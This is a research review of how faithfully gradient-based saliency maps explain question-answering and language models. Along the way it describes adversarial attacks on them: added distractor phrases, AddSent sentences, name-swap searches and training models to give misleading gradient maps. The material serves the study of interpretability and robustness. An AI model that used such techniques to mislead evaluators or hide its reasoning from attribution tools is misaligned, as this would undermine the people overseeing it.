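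Neural Programmer reached more than half of its original accuracy with a question vocabulary of only five items: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a symbol that marks a match between the question and the table. It also kept some separate information about which columns matched the question. The question often made little difference here too, as 36.9 percent of the operations the system selected were the same as for an empty question.

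The test shows that a few words are enough to answer many of the questions in these datasets. It is weaker evidence that IG ranked the words well, because the top-ranked words are also very common in questions, so keeping the most frequent words might have preserved nearly as much accuracy. Mudrakarta and colleagues did not run the test on the passage model. *How much should you ask?* (2018) describes a similar experiment on SQuAD with LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by removing words and observing the output. The model still answered some questions correctly after they had lost over 90 percent of their words.

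### Phrases that should matter and phrases that should not

If a model relies on words such as "many" and "what", adding them where they mean nothing should mislead it. Mudrakarta and colleagues made short phrases from high-attribution words, such as "in not many words", and added them to every question. A person would ignore these phrases. As a control, they did the same with phrases made from low-attribution words, such as "tell me".

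| Accuracy (%) | No added phrase | Phrases with high attributions | Control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 61.1 | 19.0 | 46.9 |
| Neural Programmer | 33.5 | 3.3 | 27.1 |

These figures combine the effects of several phrases, presumably by counting a question as correct only if the model got it right with every phrase. Single phrases lowered accuracy less. The image model scored between 31.7 and 35.5 percent with each of the three attack phrases, and between 49.8 and 55.7 percent with each control phrase.

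Without the controls, the drop to 19 percent would be weak evidence about IG. Few people begin a question with "in not many words", and a model might do badly after any unfamiliar opening. The controls measure that effect. They lowered the image model's accuracy by 14.2 points, compared with 42.1 for the attack phrases, so roughly a third of the drop could come from adding any phrase at all, and the rest from the choice of words. For Neural Programmer, adding any phrase could account for about a fifth of the drop.

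The control phrases do not perfectly match the attack phrases in length or number. Two of the three control phrases for the image model have only two words, while all the attack phrases have at least four. But the model scored 49.8 percent with the control phrase "answer this for me" and 32.5 percent with the attack phrase "in not many words", which is also four words long. For Neural Programmer, the researchers combined four attack phrases but only two control phrases. Two of the attack phrases alone lowered its accuracy to 5.6 percent, so the number of phrases does not explain the difference either.

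Attributions can also explain why a particular phrase works against Neural Programmer. The system answers a question by assembling a program of four operations, such as finding the largest value in a column and printing the name beside it. IG can score the question words separately for each operation. The word "not" pushed the system towards operations such as taking the next row or the last row, which is why adding just "in not a lot of words" to the end of the question cut accuracy to 10.0 percent. Sundararajan and colleagues had found a similar oddity in a model that sorted questions from the same collection by answer type. It treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

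The researchers used the scores to make other successful predictions. When the system was asked which nation earned the most gold medals, the word "gold" triggered an operation that takes the first row of the table. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of rank. This suggested that the system would do worse on tables with a different row order, and its accuracy fell from 33.5 to 23 percent on a set of altered tables. In other cases the system depended on words like "at" and "the". When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted such words from the questions, its accuracy fell to 28.5 percent, and in their talk slides they report a fall from 61.1 to 52.0 percent for the image model.

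Later attacks built on IG have had weaker controls. In *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)*, San Joaquin and Skubacz (2022) examined a classifier that uses BERT to decide whether a passage answers a question. In five examples per class, IG gave full stops and commas high scores for "answerable", and question marks and dashes high scores for "unanswerable". Swapping the punctuation made the classifier less confident on many examples and wrong on some. But they report no other swap for comparison, so odd punctuation in general may have caused these effects.

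A phrase that is harmless to one model can lower another's accuracy. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tried the same kind of attack on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. One of the models had the same design as the 2018 image model but was trained on VizWiz. Its accuracy fell from 48.8 percent to 44.5 with "in not many words" and to 45.9 with "answer this for me", which had been a control phrase in 2018. The difference between attack and control had almost vanished. This model had less accuracy to lose, since it scored 38.4 percent with empty questions. Halbe had also taken the attributions from a different model and dataset, and "this" was a highly attributed word there.

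### Predicting the outcome of 1,000 attacks

Mudrakarta and colleagues asked whether IG scores could explain why some of Jia and Liang's AddSent attacks on the passage model succeed and others fail. They did not add phrases to the question for this model. AddSent builds its distractor by altering words of the question, regardless of how much the model relies on them.

The researchers first read through 100 examples. Attacks tended to succeed when AddSent had changed words with low attributions. In a question about Super Bowl XXIV, "Super" had a low attribution, and an added sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" misled the model. Attacks also succeeded when they supplied a word from the question that the passage lacked. One question asked which hotel the Panthers stayed at. The passage never used the word "hotel", and an added sentence about the Vikings staying at "Chicago hotel" changed the model's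 answer. Attacks tended to fail when the added sentence lacked a highly attributed word.

The clearest example is the question "Who was Count of Melfi". AddSent produced the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco", and the model kept its correct answer. When the researchers replaced "Bracco" with "Melfi", the highly attributed word from the question, the attack worked. The new sentence still does not answer the question, since a mayor is not a count.

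Their other examples are less clear. One question asks where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. A sentence that ranked Adelaide in New Zealand failed, and one that ranked Adelaide in Australia succeeded, but the researchers had also moved the successful sentence to the front of the passage. They did this in three of their five examples. Position probably matters little on average, since Jia and Liang's ordinary BiDAF model scored 34.8 under AddSent and 34.3 when the distractor came first and contained a different fake answer. But position could still have determined whether a single attack succeeded. Mudrakarta and colleagues also show only repairs that worked, and don't report how often putting the word back fails.

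They then took 1,000 pairs of a question and an attack sentence, all with questions that the model had answered correctly on the original passage. The attack misled the model in 508 pairs and failed in 492. The researchers split the pairs by whether the attack sentence was missing a highly attributed noun or adjective from the question. Attacks failed in 63 percent of the pairs with a missing word, compared with 40 percent of the other pairs.

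The success rates are therefore 37 percent when an important word is missing and 60 percent otherwise. Mudrakarta and colleagues do not give the sizes of the groups, but they must be about 400 and 600 to produce 492 failures in total. The approximate counts are as follows.

| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly attributed word missing | 252 | 148 | 400 |
| All other pairs | 240 | 360 | 600 |

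Without the attributions, someone guessing the outcome of a single attack does best by always predicting success, which is right in 50.8 percent of cases. With the rule, the person predicts failure when an important word is missing and success otherwise, and is right in 252 + 360 = 612 of the 1,000 cases, or about 61 percent. The researchers write in their introduction that attacks are 50 percent more likely to succeed when the sentence includes the most attributed nouns. This relative figure makes the rule sound more useful for predicting a single attack than it is.

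With groups this large, a gap of 23 points is very unlikely to be chance, but it is less certain that the attributions explain it. An added sentence that lacks an important word has often lost other words too, and sharing fewer words with the question may in itself make a sentence less misleading. Jia and Liang found that short questions protect a model for this reason. Of the questions on which BiDAF Ensemble resisted the attack, 32.7 percent had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8 percent of those on which it failed. Short questions may also be more common in the group with a missing word, because IG divides its total among fewer words and AddSent always changes at least one of them.

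A control like the one for the phrases would help here. Among questions of the same length, the researchers could have compared sentences that lack a highly attributed noun with sentences that lack a noun with low attribution. They don't report this comparison or say what score counts as high. Repeating the test would take some work, since the released code, which Mudrakarta describes in *Adversarial Attacks on Question Answering models*, covers the image model and Neural Programmer but not the passage model.

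Applying the rule also requires seeing the attack sentence. The map for the Melfi question suggests that a sentence containing "Melfi" is dangerous, but someone with only the map cannot know whether the next attack will contain that word. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) addresses the harder task of predicting a model's resistance without seeing the attack.

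The specialists who made these predictions had studied many saliency maps before they settled on a rule. They suggest showing attributions to ordinary users, so that a user who notices that the model ignored a word can decide whether to trust the answer. They did not test whether users can do this.

### Irrelevant words in newer models

None of these studies repeated the 1,000-attack test on a current model, but two tested whether irrelevant words still change answers. Irrelevant additions now seem to do less damage on average. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, added unnecessary details to questions about photographs. On questions with a yes/no or numeric answer, the change in accuracy for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash ranged from a gain of 0.3 percent to a loss of 13.1 percent. For passage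 models, *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports losses of 2 to 5 F1 points from one filler word such as "really". Neither study used attributions to choose the added words, so these results are more comparable to the 2018 controls than to the 2018 attacks.

A small average drop in accuracy can also hide large drops on some questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of exam questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, fell by only 2.1 points on average, but by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero, so a person cannot foresee these failures without information about the particular model. A model's initial uncertainty modestly predicted how much its accuracy on a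 question would change, but not whether it would rise or fall. Zhang and colleagues did not try attributions.

Words without content also still influence models. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed one word at a time from a model's written reasoning and recorded when its next word changed. In one case, removing "and" was enough. They then asked the same model whether the removal would make a difference. The Qwen models they tested wrongly answered "no" for 31 to 80 percent of these influential words, depending on the model and dataset. Human annotators judged 87 percent of a set of 150 influential words that one model had dismissed to be superfluous to the reasoning. So neither the model nor a sensible reader would have picked out most of these words without a measurement. This is weaker evidence than a successful attack,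 because a different next word may not lead to a different final answer.

Even an accurate measure of a sentence's influence does not show whether that influence is harmful. Hong and colleagues blocked a medical model's attention to each sentence of a case history in turn and recorded how much its decision weakened. The most influential sentence could be a distractor or the key clinical finding, so they also measured how poorly each sentence fit the rest of the case in the model's internal representations. When a distractor had turned a right answer into a wrong one, it was the worst-fitting sentence 78 to 93 percent of the time. Blocking a sentence only when it was both the most influential and a poor fit raised accuracy on their distractor benchmark by 17 to 23 points, but lowered it by about 2 points on the same questions without distractors.

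## Deleting the words that gradients rank as unimportant

If a saliency map ranks the words of a question correctly, deleting the lowest-scoring words one by one should leave only the important ones. Feng, Wallace and colleagues tested this with input reduction (*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, 2018). Input reduction shortens each question separately, whereas the overstability test kept one list of words for a whole dataset. Often only one or two words were left, and no reader would have picked them as important.

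### One question, word by word

Feng and colleagues define a word's importance as the drop in the probability of the model's original answer when that word is removed. Measuring this directly takes one run of the model per word, so they estimate it by multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding. They report that they remove the same words using the estimate as they do using the direct measurement.

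1. Score every word of the question, leaving the passage whole.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shortened question. If it selects exactly the same answer span, go back to step 1 and compute new scores.
4. If the answer changes, undo the last deletion and stop.

The scores can be negative, so the lowest-scoring word is often one whose removal should make the model more confident. The procedure therefore partly causes the model's high confidence at the end.

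Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can also stop the process early, when a different order would have removed more words. To find the shortest possible questions, Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which keeps up to five shortened versions and tries deleting each of the five lowest-scoring words from each version. The search narrows as the question shrinks, and with four words or fewer it considers only the lowest-scoring word.

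The clearest example uses a passage about two American football teams. The Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. DrQA, a span selector older than BERT, answers "Stanford University" at every step.

| Question given to the model | Probability of the start | Probability of the end |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
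| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first word deleted was "Broncos", and without it a reader cannot tell which team the question is about. The model's confidence hardly changed until "Where" was deleted. Other questions shrank further. For example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

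### How people did on the leftovers

Feng and colleagues ran the same procedure on two other tasks. In SNLI, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, and they shortened only the second sentence. In VQA, a model answers a question about a photograph, and they shortened only the question. The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

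For each task, they then took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowdworkers worked from the original text and another from the reduced text.

| Human score (F1 for SQuAD, otherwise % correct) | Original | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
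| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The model would score 100 percent on all of these, but only because the procedure discards any deletion that changes its answer. Nobody searched for fragments that people could still answer. The table also shows that some fragments keep enough meaning for a person to answer correctly. In one contradiction, the first sentence describes a man in a white shirt adjusting dials, and the second, "a man is sleeping", is reduced to "sleeping".

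In a second comparison, crowdworkers saw the original text with two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words deleted at random, and chose the one they preferred. They chose the input reduction version 53.7 percent of the time on SQuAD and between 42 and 51 percent on the three SNLI classes. On these datasets, the words that the gradient had preserved looked almost like a random selection to them. They showed a clearer preference only on VQA, where they chose the input reduction version 61.6 percent of the time.

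### Overconfidence and shifting scores

Feng and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that neural networks are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. DrQA was trained only on complete questions, each with an answer in the passage, so its training never rewarded low confidence on the question "did". Overfitting late in training can also cause overconfidence, but copies of DrQA saved earlier in training gave similar results.

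Their second explanation is that the importance scores change as words are removed. One question asks, "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The procedure removes "contest", then "QuickBooks", then "advertisement", eventually leaving only "What". "Advertisement" was the most important word in the question just before "QuickBooks" was removed and the least important just after.

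This can happen even when every score is correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full question, 0.89 without "QuickBooks", 0.50 without "advertisement", and 0.90 without either. "QuickBooks" has an importance of 0.01 and "advertisement" 0.40, so "QuickBooks" is deleted first. Removing "advertisement" now raises the probability from 0.89 to 0.90, which gives it an importance of −0.01. Each score measures the effect of removing one word from the text at that step, so the first two scores could not have predicted the effect of removing both words.

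Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FrugalPrompt*, a method for shortening the prompts of large language models, put this problem into a formula. If $q$ words are deleted and $s_i$ is the score of deleted word $i$, the increase in the model's loss is at most

$$C \sum_i s_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\, q(q-1).$$

The constant $C$ converts scores into loss, and $\gamma$ limits how much extra harm any two deletions can do together. The bound holds only if the scores are faithful enough that $C s_i$ caps the harm of deleting word $i$ alone. Even then, the second term grows with the number of pairs of deleted words, from zero for one deletion to 45 for ten, and choosing the lowest-scoring words does not reduce it. Deletions can also change a different kind of score. *DAC* (2025), another prompt-shortening method, ranks tokens partly by how unpredictable they are, and many of these values changed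 substantially once the preceding tokens were removed.

### Training the model to be unsure

If overconfidence is the problem, one remedy is to train the model to be unsure about reduced questions. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the whole training set and collected the leftovers. They then continued training to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big).$$

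The first sum rewards correct answers $y$ to ordinary inputs $x$. In the second, $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities on a reduced input $\tilde{x}$. Entropy is highest when all answers are equally probable. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed, and on SQuAD it rose from 77.4 to 78.0. Input reduction on the retrained model left an average of 4.97 words on SQuAD, up from 2.27. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. The human score on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6, and on VQA from 40.6 to 51.9. The changes on SNLI were small, and one of the three classes got slightly worse.

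Longer leftovers are easier to answer whichever words they contain, so the human scores alone prove little. But people now preferred the SQuAD leftovers to random ones of the same length 62.8 percent of the time. Training on questions shortened at random did not produce longer leftovers, so the gradient's choice of words mattered.

It is less clear whether the retrained model processes complete questions any differently, because it may only have learned to recognise fragments. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) found in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* that this is easy to learn. When they gave RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, an extra label for meaningless text, it identified at least 95 percent of such inputs on five datasets. They also repeated the entropy remedy, which made the model much less certain on meaningless text but in some cases lowered its accuracy on normal text by more than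 one point.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, three members of the original team, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), later tried changing the measure of confidence instead. They scored a word by how much removing it reduced the share of similar training examples that supported the prediction. On film reviews averaging 20 words, this highlighted 3.7 words per review, compared with 5.3 for the gradient, and fewer of them looked irrelevant. This is evidence of plausibility, since the researchers judged the maps mainly by whether the highlighted words made sense to people.

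### Newer models

Gupta and colleagues also ran a simpler version of input reduction on RoBERTa, deleting the lower-ranked half of the tokens all at once. The model kept its prediction for 69 to 83 percent of examples, depending on the dataset, while random guessing would have matched the original prediction for 33 to 50 percent. Crowdworkers judged 86 percent of the shortened texts meaningless. Three standard calibration methods, which match a model's average confidence to its accuracy, made almost no difference to how often the model kept its prediction after this and similar changes. However, none of the datasets involved questions about a passage.

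*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* reports a cruder test of BERT on SQuAD 2.0 that keeps only the first word of each question. F1 fell from 75.6 to less than half that. So keeping an arbitrary word does not usually preserve a correct answer, although this model had learned to abstain, which DrQA could not do.

Generative models also tolerate some deletion. Raiyan and colleagues kept the top-ranked half of the tokens in prompts for Llama-3 70B. With one scoring method, accuracy fell from 87.4 to 81.6 percent on question answering and from 91.9 to 23.1 percent on mathematics. They suspect that some test questions were in the model's training data, which would make the question answering result look better than it is. The scores also came from a small BERT model, not Llama, so the experiment measures how much of a prompt is redundant and cannot test a map of Llama's own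 behaviour. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) is even less like input reduction, because it deletes question words by part of speech.

### Is the map wrong, or the model?

The low score for "Broncos" may be wrong, in which case the model did use the word to choose between the two teams and answered the fragments for some unrelated reason. If the score is right, the model never used the team's name, but matched "where" and "practice" to a place near the word "practiced" and would have given the same answer about either team.

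Feng and colleagues blame the model for this example. They consider the low score for "Broncos" accurate, because deleting the word leaves the answer and its probability almost unchanged. They are more critical of maps when the strange behaviour appears only after several deletions, because a map of the full question doesn't show it.

Deletion alone cannot settle the matter, because it produces text unlike anything in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's output on such text depends partly on its random starting weights and other settings, and not only on what it learned. Their remedy, almost the reverse of the entropy one, is to train the model on randomly shortened inputs with the correct labels, so that it learns what a fragment does and does not indicate.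 This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six text classification datasets. Running input reduction on a SQuAD model trained this way would show how much of the original result came from unfamiliar text.

A more direct test is to replace "Broncos" with "Panthers", which keeps the question grammatical but changes the right answer. Feng and colleagues did not do this, but Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, ran a similar test on BERT. They replaced names in SQuAD 2.0 questions and looked for versions where BERT gave its old answer with a higher probability. In one passage, the Spanish rename Fort Caroline "San Mateo". Asked what *Robert Oppenheimer* was renamed to after the Spanish attack, BERT still answered "San Mateo", and its probability rose from 0.98 to 0.99. Their largest search found such a replacement for 54.7 percent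 of the questions that BERT had tried to answer. Of 100 successful replacements they sampled, 84 produced well-formed questions that the old answer no longer fitted.

This supports the view that the model is at fault, because broken text cannot explain these failures. But the search does not show that BERT usually ignores names, because it could try thousands of versions of each question and needed only one to succeed. The search also did not use saliency maps, so an experiment is still needed to check whether the names that can be replaced are the ones with low scores.

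Welbl and colleagues then trained BERT to treat questions with randomly replaced names as unanswerable. The success rate of the same search fell to 18.9 percent, and the model's F1 under AddSent rose from 66.0 to 70.3. Distractor sentences may therefore lower F1 partly because models rely too little on the names in the question.

Retraining is another way to tell the two readings apart. If the leftovers contain real patterns from the dataset, a new model should be able to learn the task from them alone. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using small photographs reduced to 5 percent of their pixels. A network trained and tested on the leftovers was 92.5 percent accurate, the same as on whole images, compared with 50.3 percent for randomly chosen pixels. People were 19.2 percent accurate on the leftovers. The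 network's accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because a trained network chose the pixels and its choice could itself reveal the class. Carter and colleagues point out that Feng and colleagues did not run this test on text. The nearest evidence for text is that a second SNLI model gave the same prediction as the first on 81.3 percent of 150 reduced examples, which suggests that both had learned the same shortcuts.

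Whether a reader should trust a faint "Broncos" depends on whether the model or the map is at fault. If the model is at fault, the faint word is the most useful part of the map, because it shows that a question about the Panthers may also get "Stanford University". A reader who dismisses the map because it looks odd will miss this, and a method designed to produce sensible-looking maps would hide it. If the map is at fault, the faint word will lead the reader to predict a mistake that the model does not make. Asking the model about the Panthers would show which is at fault for this question.

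## Testing faithfulness by deletion and by comparison with human rationales

Checking a map one question at a time is slow, so researchers usually score maps over whole datasets. The two most common measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the model's answer falls when the tester removes the highlighted (highest-scoring) words. Sufficiency is how close that probability stays to its original value when only the highlighted words remain. Unlike comprehensiveness, input reduction deletes the lowest-scoring words.

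Suppose the question is whether gravity causes precipitation to fall, and the model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.90. The map highlights "falls", "under" and "gravity" in the passage. Without these words the probability is 0.40, so comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.50. With only these words the probability is 0.80, a drop of 0.10. Some papers report that drop as the sufficiency score, so lower is better, and others subtract it from 1, so higher is better. Many also compare the result with an empty input. If the probability on an empty input is 0.20, the difference between the full and empty inputs is 0.70. Removing the highlighted words eliminates 0.50/0.70, or 71 percent, of that difference, and keeping only those words preserves 0.60/0.70, or 86 percent.

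The result depends on how many words count as highlighted, so researchers often repeat the calculation with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and average the scores.

These measures work poorly for answer spans. A model cannot select "gravity" from a passage that no longer contains it, so any map that highlights the answer gets a high comprehensiveness score, even if it doesn't show why the model chose it. The two reading comprehension datasets in *ERASER* avoid this problem because the model only has to classify. In BoolQ, it answers yes/no questions about documents that average 3,583 tokens. In MultiRC, it judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true, and the passages average 303 tokens.

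### Passages with holes

The main objection to both measures is that a passage with deleted words is unlike the text the model was trained on, so the probability may fall whichever words are deleted. Hase and colleagues raised this objection against deletion tests in general.

Deleting randomly chosen words also makes the text strange, so comparing against random deletion partly controls for that effect. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared six measures by how often each one ranked a real attribution above random scores. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and also needed fewer runs of the model.

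Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, got much worse results from a similar comparison. They used five attribution methods, including IG and gradient times input, on four datasets. For RoBERTa on MultiRC, the real attribution scored better than a random one in 43.4 percent of comparisons on comprehensiveness and only 28.2 percent on sufficiency. Ties may explain part of this, since a tie counts as a failure. But the comparison cannot show whether the maps or the measures are at fault, because it assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones.

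Zhao and Aletras blame the measures. They randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero instead of deleting whole words. For tokens with high scores, they keep more of the numbers when testing sufficiency and fewer when testing comprehensiveness. On MultiRC, this raised the success rate of sufficiency to 52.7 percent but lowered that of comprehensiveness to 40.6 percent. An embedding with half its numbers set to zero does not correspond to a word either, so the objection still applies, though less strongly.

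Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, answer it more directly by replacing the deleted words with fluent text.

1. An attribution method finds the tokens that led the model to its label instead of the runner-up label.
2. The tester masks the top 10 percent of these tokens.
3. A second language model, trained to complete masked text to fit a given label, fills the gaps so that the text fits the runner-up label.
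4. If the first model's label does not change, the tester masks another 10 percent and tries again, up to a limit of 50 percent.

One test of faithfulness deletes the tokens with the highest saliency scores until the model's answer changes. The fewer tokens this takes, the more faithful the attribution. The changed text is a counterfactual, a version of the input that should lead to a different output.

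A sentence in the new text counted as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original sentences. This check was run on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. One was fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and the other was trained to follow instructions in general.

| Abnormal sentences (%) | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
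| Important tokens deleted | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Important tokens replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Important tokens rewritten fluently | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |

Each range covers three attribution methods. Crude deletion disturbed the instruction-tuned model far more than the fine-tuned one, which matters because most people now use instruction-tuned models. The fine-tuned model's low figures are only partly reassuring, since fine-tuning may have weakened its ability to recognise odd text. However, all the ways of changing the text ranked the attribution methods similarly for that model, whereas only the fluent rewrites gave similar rankings for the instruction-tuned model.

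On film reviews, the fine-tuned model changed its label after an average of 33.4 percent of tokens were masked when they were chosen by gradient norm, 45.7 percent when chosen by IG, and 44.6 percent when chosen at random. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 41.5, 44.7 and 44.8 percent. Gradient norm therefore identified useful words, especially in the fine-tuned model, and IG did no better than chance. But this version of IG used only five points on the path from a reference input of zeros, while Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300. All three datasets were for classification, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh leave question answering to future work.

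### Scores on reading comprehension

There is less direct evidence on reading comprehension, and the scores are low. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that removing the words the gradient ranked highest lowered the answer's probability on BoolQ by only 0.03, compared with 0.09 for LIME. The model's F1 was only 58.4, so it may have made little use of the passage. If so, few words in the passage would have affected the answer, whichever map was used to look for them. The same paper shows that both measures can rise sharply while the model's F1 stays the same, so a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness if someone has optimised for it.

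The closest test for span selection on SQuAD comes from Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*. They calculated IG for every passage word, using 50 points and a reference input of zeros, then removed words from the highest score down until the model answered incorrectly. For BERT, they had to remove 7.2 percent of the passage on average, compared with 16.1 percent for BiDAF, 16.5 percent for QANet and 21.5 percent for DCN, another older span selector.

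Ramnath and colleagues take these low figures to mean that IG correctly identifies the words each model depends on. The evidence for this is weak because they did not remove random words for comparison. They also point out that a model's answer may change simply because the deleted words include the answer. BERT's figure may therefore mean only that IG usually put the answer near the top of the list.

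A developer can also deliberately train a model to produce misleading gradient maps. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) did this in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* with little change in the models' accuracy, including on SQuAD. Integrated gradients (IG) was the most resistant to this manipulation.

### The same gradient can give different rankings

A gradient map also depends on the method for reducing each embedding's gradient to one number and on which output the map explains. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) varied both in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They used sentence pairs, as in SNLI, so the results may not carry over exactly to question answering.

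Faithfulness can also be tested without deletion, by giving a multilingual model the same sentences in English and in translation, matching the words, and correlating their scores. This assumes that a faithful method should explain similar inputs in similar ways. In one such test, gradient times input had a correlation of 0.06 when the numbers for each word were averaged, which keeps their signs, and 0.72 when their norm was used. For integrated gradients (IG), the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.61. How the numbers were combined into one score therefore affected the correlation more than the choice between these two methods.

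However, a method can be consistent across languages without being faithful. For example, a method that always highlighted the rarest words would probably do well on this test, whatever the model relied on. Zaman and Belinkov's results support this concern. Layer activation, which scores words by the size of the model's internal values, had the second-highest correlation, 0.70. But its scores were the same whichever output they explained, so it cannot show why the model preferred one label to another.

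The rankings by comprehensiveness and sufficiency also changed depending on whether Zaman and Belinkov explained the score of the model's top label or the loss for the gold label. For the top label, the norm of the plain gradient had a comprehensiveness of 0.316, compared with 0.310 for the norm of IG. For the loss, the plain gradient scored 0.301 and IG scored 0.316. On sufficiency, switching from the top label to the loss moved the averaged version of IG from tenth of thirteen methods to first. These differences are small, and Zaman and Belinkov think noise from unnatural text hides the real differences between methods. Explaining the loss for the gold label is also a poor choice for adversarial passages, because the saliency map then explains the correct answer instead of the model's mistake.

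### Models that write their answers

Generative models raise another problem because they often write several sentences of reasoning before they answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that most attribution methods connect the answer directly to the prompt and ignore what the model wrote in between. For example, one question in MorehopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, asks how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. A model might write that the director is Martha Coolidge and then count the letters in "Martha".

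Suppose the final sentence gets 80 percent of its attribution from that first step and 20 percent from the question, while the first step gets all of its attribution from a passage sentence about the film. An ordinary map ignores the 80 percent because it belongs to text the model wrote itself. An attribution graph passes it back to the passage sentence. If $A$ is the table of direct influences, with each row for a generated token adding up to 1, the total influences are

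$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This adds up the influence along every route from the prompt to the answer. To keep the totals stable, the method sets negative attributions to zero, so the graph cannot show that a sentence counted against an answer.

Walker and Ewetz tested the graphs on 500 MorehopQA examples. They replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and tracked the probability of the original output. The scores below are the area under the curve of that probability, so lower is better.

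| MorehopQA | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, graph | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.233 |

The graphs improved all three methods and two others that Walker and Ewetz tried. But IG with a graph still did worse than the other two methods without one. The method that replaces one sentence at a time has an unfair advantage, since it uses the same end-of-text markers as the test. ReAGent does not have this advantage, because it replaces text with plausible words from another model, and it still did much better than IG. The comparison does not include random scores, so it is unclear whether IG was better than chance.

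Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, did include random scores. They also found a flaw in the soft measures that keep or remove parts of the text in proportion to the attributions. A method whose scores are higher on average keeps more text, and may look better for that reason alone. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while IG kept only 18.

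They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the average matches a fixed target. For example, if the target is 0.7, scores of 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, are replaced by their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5. With the same target, every method keeps the same expected share of words. They repeated the test for targets from 5 to 95 percent and combined the results into one score.

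The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On BoolQ, gradient saliency and integrated gradients (IG) beat random scores for both models. The comprehensiveness of gradient saliency was 18 percent above random for one model and 24 percent for the other, compared with 14 and 18 percent for IG. Gradient saliency was also slightly ahead of IG on sufficiency. This is the best evidence here that gradient maps contain information about a generative model's reading comprehension, though it concerns only yes/no answers.

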